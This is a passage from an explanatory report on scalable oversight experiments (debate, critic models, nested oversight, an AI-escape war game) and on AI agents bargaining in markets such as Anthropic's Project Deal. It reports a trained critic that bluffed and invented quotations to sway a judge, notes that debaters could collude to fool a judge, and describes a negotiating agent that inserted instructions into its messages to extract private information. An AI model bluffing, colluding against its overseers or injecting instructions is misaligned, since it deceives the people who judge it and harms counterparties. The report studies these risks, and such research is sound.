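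The critic even invented quotations when the judge had to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first. Letting the solver reply to the critic made this judge's verdicts more accurate, although replies had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. Replies may have helped here because training had taught this critic to bluff, which gave the solver something worth rebutting.

### Rating the players

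None of these experiments covers a wide range of capability gaps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to do so with four games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it:

- debate;
- Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer;
- a search for flaws that another model has planted in computer code;
- a war game in which a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping.

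The paper measures general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. Each model also receives two Elo ratings for every game, one as overseer and one as opponent, based on its results against the other models. Each game rating rises linearly with general ability between a lower and an upper plateau. A toddler who loses every game of chess is on the lower plateau, because being slightly cleverer wouldn't change the results. A perfect player is on the upper plateau, because more general ability can't improve their play.

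The paper tests this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once a model has found this strategy, extra intelligence doesn't help it.

### Supervising in stages

If a trusted model cannot supervise a much stronger one directly, it might supervise one that is only slightly stronger. Once people trust that model, it could supervise the next, and so on. The paper calls this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

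Dividing the gap into stages helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each player's game rating rises by one point for each point of their general ability. An opponent with 400 more points of general ability is level with the overseer, who succeeds half the time. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal stages, all three succeed 56% of the time.

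If the game gives neither side an advantage, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages succeed 6% of the time. The extra stage adds another chance to fail and doesn't make the first stage safe enough to offset that risk.

Using the best number of stages for each game, the paper estimates these success rates at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
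| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Planted code flaws | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games mainly because its judge chooses between two answers. A judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games, according to the paper. Debate therefore beats guessing by only 1.7 percentage points, a smaller gain than overseers make in any of the other games.

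More encouragingly for debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters did not become better at defeating them. According to the paper, this is expected because both debaters in a match are equally persuasive and only one of them is arguing for the wrong answer. With planted code flaws, by contrast, ability helped the attackers more. Stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked, though they did not hide their flaws better.

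### What the ratings can support

The success rates at a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, at most 274 points apart. The calculation also extends the fitted lines without allowing for the upper plateau that the theory predicts. Debate was tested on only 20 questions from each of four collections, too few to distinguish 51.7% from 50%, and in one collection more capable judges did hardly any better.

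The games are also much simpler than real supervision. Researchers told the models to act as opponents, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. Two debaters might cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other.

Another problem is that the product rule treats the stages as independent. If each model in a chain has learned the same blind spot from its predecessor, one trick could defeat every stage. The estimates could therefore be wrong in either direction, and a 10% success rate in a code game does not mean that real supervision has a 10% chance of working.

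The ratings are more useful for comparing the rules of different games. A game's rules are more promising if extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent, as it does in debate. This comparison still assumes that the trend continues beyond the models tested, but it doesn't rely on an exact percentage.

### One persuader or two

A judge may also be easier to persuade than the early debate experiments suggested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader tried to change someone's view of a British policy in a text conversation. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further.

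The AI models' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they could provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human writing speed and length, they made only about 12, and did no better than debaters who had since practised against them.

Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Within months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, but this fading doesn't help a judge who gives a verdict immediately after a debate.

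Supporters of debate can reply that each of these listeners heard only one persuader, which makes the study a better test of consultancy than of debate. In a debate, an equally fast and well-informed opponent can answer every claim. If both sides are equally persuasive, the effects of their persuasiveness should cancel out. Word limits like those in Kenton and colleagues' experiment may also be an easy way to keep either side from overwhelming the judge, although a short critique may leave out what the judge needs to understand a subtle mistake.

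The reply shows that debate can remove an advantage in skill, but the truthful side also has to be easier to support. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows this in a simple model. Two debaters choose in turn between a true and a false answer, and each mainly wants the judge to pick its own answer. If evidence for the truth is even slightly more convincing and the debate is long enough, both choose the truth, because the second debater could otherwise choose it and win. The same reasoning leads both to choose the falsehood when the evidence for it is slightly more convincing.

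Some evidence suggests that the truth does not have this advantage by default. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven AI judges and instructed some of them to hold false background beliefs. When the judges were all copies of one model, a minority defending the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while a minority defending the wrong answer corrected itself only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. Being right did not protect the outnumbered copies, though the copies given false beliefs may simply have followed that instruction more closely.

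Kenton and colleagues tested more directly whether the truth has an advantage by rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions. The judge's verdicts were apparently too hard to change, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn how to argue for correct solutions.

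The strongest evidence that debate favours the truth comes from tasks where a debater can give the judge something to check. A critic who claims that a program is faulty can supply an input on which it fails, and the judge can run through the program with that input instead of trusting the critic. Elasky and colleagues found their gains on problems of this kind. They have not tested whether critics help as much with a research plan or a piece of writing, where the judge may have no quick way to confirm a correct objection.

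## A marketplace where stronger and weaker AI agents bargained

Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain may see only the final deal, unlike a debate judge, who hears both sides. In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings to see what happens when some agents are better than others. People with the weaker model made fewer deals and got worse prices, but they rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger model did.

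### Four versions of one market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco each received $100 and an agent to spend it. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should bargain. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack, and closed deals without asking anyone for approval.

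Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the versions differed or which one was real until they completed a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

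Because the same people offered the same goods in every version, Anthropic could estimate how much the model mattered:

- People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku.
- Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item.
- Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers for the same item.

The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

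The missing deals may have mattered even more than the prices. With two people in each of the 186 deals, the average participant took part in 5.4, so losing two deals is a large reduction. However, not every deal was worth having, since one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

The price estimates could also be somewhat too high. They cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, as well as at bargaining over them.

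### What the participants noticed

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on another seven-point scale, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

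Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the rankings are weak evidence for this. In a group of 28, at least 20 people would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. The rankings also cover everything a person bought and sold, so someone could notice that Haiku got worse prices and still prefer its results because it found a lamp they wanted.

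The fairness ratings are better evidence because they concern single deals, but they may not measure who gained more. If a seller would accept as little as $30 for a bike and the buyer would pay up to $70, both are better off at either $38 or $65, and either price could seem fair.

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic who traded with colleagues, using money they had just been given. They had less reason to examine prices than people selling a house to a stranger would. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey.

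### Asking for a tough bargainer

Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to negotiate hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item or the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and no longer statistically significant.

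Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, so people who asked for tough bargaining may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's later experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), varied the instructions directly. Employees in six offices each offered a book and chatted with an agent for five minutes, and the agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

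According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, agents instructed to be tough had a slight advantage in the book market. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would get a book.

Anthropic found that agents knowing too little about their owners hurt participants in that market more than poor trading did. When an agent compared two books, it agreed with its owner about which was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent can therefore bargain well for a book its owner doesn't want.

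### Patience

Economic theory offers a different account of bargaining power, one that doesn't involve skill. In the standard model, from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money until one accepts the other's offer. Players value money less the later they receive it, and a player's patience, like that of the AI in Thompson's model, is the value today of a dollar received one round later.

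Suppose a seller with patience d1 makes the first offer to a buyer with patience d2. Let x be the share the seller gets whenever it is the seller's turn to propose. Vidal's *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution* outlines a derivation, which works as follows:

1. If the buyer refuses, the buyer makes the next offer. The seller will accept d1·x at that point, because waiting another round to receive x is worth no more.
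2. The buyer can therefore keep 1 − d1·x in the next round, which is worth d2(1 − d1·x) today.
3. The seller offers the buyer exactly that amount now and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2(1 − d1·x).

Solving for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If the seller's patience (d1) is 0.95, the buyer's (d2) is 0.90, and the seller proposes first, the seller gets 0.10/0.145, or about 69%. The buyer accepts the remaining 31% immediately, because refusing would bring 34% a round later, which is worth 31% today. If the buyer proposed first, the seller would still get about 66%. If the seller's patience rose to 0.99, its share as first proposer would be 92%. Patience therefore matters much more than going first in this example.

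The formula assumes that both players know each other's patience and calculate perfectly. When they don't, ability can affect the split. In the example, a buyer who doesn't realise that holding out is worth 31% might accept 20%, leaving the seller with 11 percentage points more than patience alone would give.

### Somewhere else to go

The other main source of bargaining power is an outside option, meaning whatever a party can get by leaving. In Project Deal, an agent that found the price too high could leave without being punished, unlike a state that refuses a demand backed by the threat of force.

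An alternative improves a bargainer's deal only if it is worth more than what they would get without it. Suppose a seller has no use for a bike that one buyer values at $100, and both are equally patient. Without other buyers, they would agree on about $50. If a second buyer would pay at most $40, the price stays at about $50, because the first buyer knows that the seller would rather take $50 than sell to the second for $40. If the second buyer would pay $70, the first has to pay about $70 to get the bike. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) gives the general result that the price approaches max(h/2, l) as the players become more patient, where h and l are the higher and lower buyers' valuations.

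The principle depends on how the parties expect one another to respond to a refusal. Abreu and Manea show that if everyone expects the seller to return to whichever buyer just refused, the buyers compete less. The price can then fall to $50, even though the second buyer would pay $70. If the first buyer expects a refusal to cause a long delay, the price can approach $100.

Experiments with people support much of the theory. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that the principle predicted outcomes well. However, *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which used players with unequal patience, found that fairness and learning also affected the result, partly because people tended to refuse unequal offers.

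### Stronger models hold out longer

Negotiations between AI models allow a closer test, because researchers can state each agent's patience exactly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller made a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resold it for $60. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and neither earned anything if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but each knew the other's patience.

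Within one family of models, the stronger model got more of the gains. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the gains. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer. GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer as the seller and earned $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the owner is patient enough. At a patience of 0.9, an extra 0.43 rounds reduces the value of a deal by about 4%, which is much less than GPT-5.2's advantage. At 0.4, it reduces the value by about a third, which would wipe out the advantage.

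*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found a similar relationship between speed and profit. In negotiations that the model opened as the seller, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro reached a deal in 2.1 rounds on average and kept about 55% of the gains, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.4 rounds and kept at least 75%.

The stated patience also affected the split, but less than theory predicts. When Liang and Xu gave the buyer a patience of 0.9 and the seller 0.4, buyers got 70.9% of the gains, compared with about 91% in the theoretical benchmark. With the numbers reversed, buyers got 40.2%, compared with a benchmark of 13%. The models split the gains more evenly than patience alone would suggest, as people did in the earlier experiment.

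The four factors in Liang and Xu's analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation in the split. They report that patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total. Much of the outcome of an individual negotiation depended on other things, including which company's model was bargaining.

Firms can use patience more deliberately than people can. Because AI agents can exchange many offers in a minute, even an owner in a hurry can instruct an agent to bargain as though it had plenty of time. This may work better than telling the agent to be aggressive, because it gives the agent a reason to reject an offer. In the experiment, though, each agent was told as a fact how patient the other was. In a real market, the other side might not believe an agent that says it is in no hurry.

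### Why a weak seller can lose more than a weak buyer

The financial cost of using a weak agent also depends on whether it is buying or selling. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller and the buyer's model changed.

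To estimate the financial cost, the researchers compared pairs of unequal models with a baseline in which the stronger DeepSeek-R1 played both roles.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from list price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
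| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The list price probably explains much of this asymmetry. Strong sellers gave strong buyers a discount of only about 6%, so a buyer who didn't bargain would lose just that discount. A weak seller, however, could keep lowering the price until it reached the wholesale cost.

The 14.1% is the fall in what buyers paid, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as a loss of profit. The effect on profit would be larger. A seller who pays $75 for an item and sells it for $94 makes a profit of $19. If the price falls by 14%, to about $81, the profit falls by more than two-thirds, to about $6.

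Some buyer agents with budgets 20% above the list price revealed their budgets early, and the sellers then persuaded them to pay more than the list price. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, by up to about nine percentage points. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can buy only at a discount. But owners still have reason to be cautious about telling an agent how much money is available.

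### When ability does not predict the split

The advantage of stronger models is less reliable when the two models come from different companies. Liang and Xu paired the flagship models of three companies with one another. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the gains as a seller, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.2 and 47.9% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Qwen3-Max could find a good contract but let the buyer have most of the benefit. When it bargained with a copy of itself, the two together captured 98.7% of the possible gains, slightly more than two copies of GPT-5.2.

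This result shows that models of similar general ability can differ greatly as bargainers. Liang and Xu go further, arguing that more capable models lose their advantage when they bargain with models from other companies. But they did not pair one company's flagship with another's weak model, so a large enough capability gap might still decide the outcome.

Bargaining can also depend on which language the models use. In *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), older models divided 100 units, and their first offers averaged 43 in English and 38 in Punjabi. In a separate buying and selling game, language had no significant effect on which side gained more.

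A model may also fail to use the advantages it has. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiated the price of a house. The seller would not accept less than $225,000, and the buyer could not pay more than $235,000. People in the same situation typically settled on $230,000. The researchers then told the agents, for example, that the seller urgently needed cash or that the buyer had other houses to choose from. When the agents also had details of the house and its neighbourhood, the median price in all six scenarios was $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini and at or near $235,000 for GPT-4.1-nano.

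Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored their leverage, but two features of the experiment complicate that conclusion. The buyers' instructions in these scenarios set a target price of $225,000, so a buyer who insisted on it was following instructions. Also, under the outside option principle, other houses at about the same price need not get the buyer a better deal. A seller's need for cash, however, should lower the price by making the seller impatient. GPT-4.1-nano still sold for $235,000 in that case, which suggests that neither side made proper use of the information.

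Shah and colleagues also found that better models did not negotiate better. They tested only four small OpenAI models, each against itself, so this is weak evidence about stronger models or unequal pairs. The newer models that Liang and Xu tested did respond to differences in patience, perhaps because they were more capable or because they received exact numbers instead of a story about a seller in a recession.

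The experiments suggest that greater ability helps most when the weaker agent makes mistakes the other side can exploit, such as settling too soon or revealing its budget. It helps less when a list price or a good alternative limits the loss from a mistake. Between two competent agents, patience and bargaining habits may matter more than scores on general tests.

### How a person could tell

A weaker party that makes only a few deals has little chance of noticing a small loss in each one. Suppose the prices of comparable items typically vary by $10 around their average, and a weak agent loses $2.50 per deal. After five deals, the average is uncertain by 10/√5, or about $4.50, which is more than the loss. After 64 deals, the uncertainty falls to $1.25, half the loss, and the loss starts to become detectable. A participant in Project Deal made five or six deals, but a marketplace that handles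 thousands could detect the loss quickly.

The marketplace could assign different models to users at random, as Anthropic did, and publish the average price each model gets. Users would then learn how well their agents bargained without judging any single deal. Comparing models would be harder if users brought their own agents, because people who pay for better ones may also own better goods.

Price records can help with a single deal if similar items have sold recently. In the house negotiations, the agents saw the prices of three nearby homes, which had all sold for about $124 or $125 per square foot. At that rate, the 1,846-square-foot house was worth about $230,000, the price people usually agreed on. GPT-4o-mini had these figures and still settled on $225,000. An owner could have done the same calculation and noticed that the agent was about to sell for $5,000 too little. A handmade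 painting has no such record, and a ten-year-old folding bike that needs repairs may not have one either.

Deals that lose money are easier to catch than some other mistakes because they break a definite rule. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagships never did when they bargained with copies of themselves. A simple program can prevent most of these losses for a seller by rejecting any payment below the cost of production, such as $1,200 for 40 units that cost $30 each to make. For a buyer, the program also needs an estimate of demand. But such a check would have approved GPT-5-mini's average profit of $680, because it can't detect that GPT-5.2 would have earned $931.

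A second agent could read the negotiation for subtler mistakes. Even without knowing the right price, it could warn the owner that the first agent had revealed its budget or accepted the opening offer. It might also notice manipulation. 凤凰网 reports that in one of more than 180,000 negotiations run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, an agent tried to make its opponent reveal private information by inserting instructions into its messages. A different model would be a better choice for the second agent, because the same model might overlook the same things.

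Alternatively, the second agent could seek another offer, which would give the owner a price to compare with the first and might improve the deal. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby in Project Deal, it asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Even an offer too low to help the seller bargain is evidence of what the item is worth.

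Anthropic is considering how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation, according to 凤凰网. Asking for approval more often would help users catch mistakes they can recognise, such as buying a second snowboard. But a user asked to approve selling a broken bike for $38 would probably agree, unless the agent also showed what similar bikes had sold for or what another buyer had offered.
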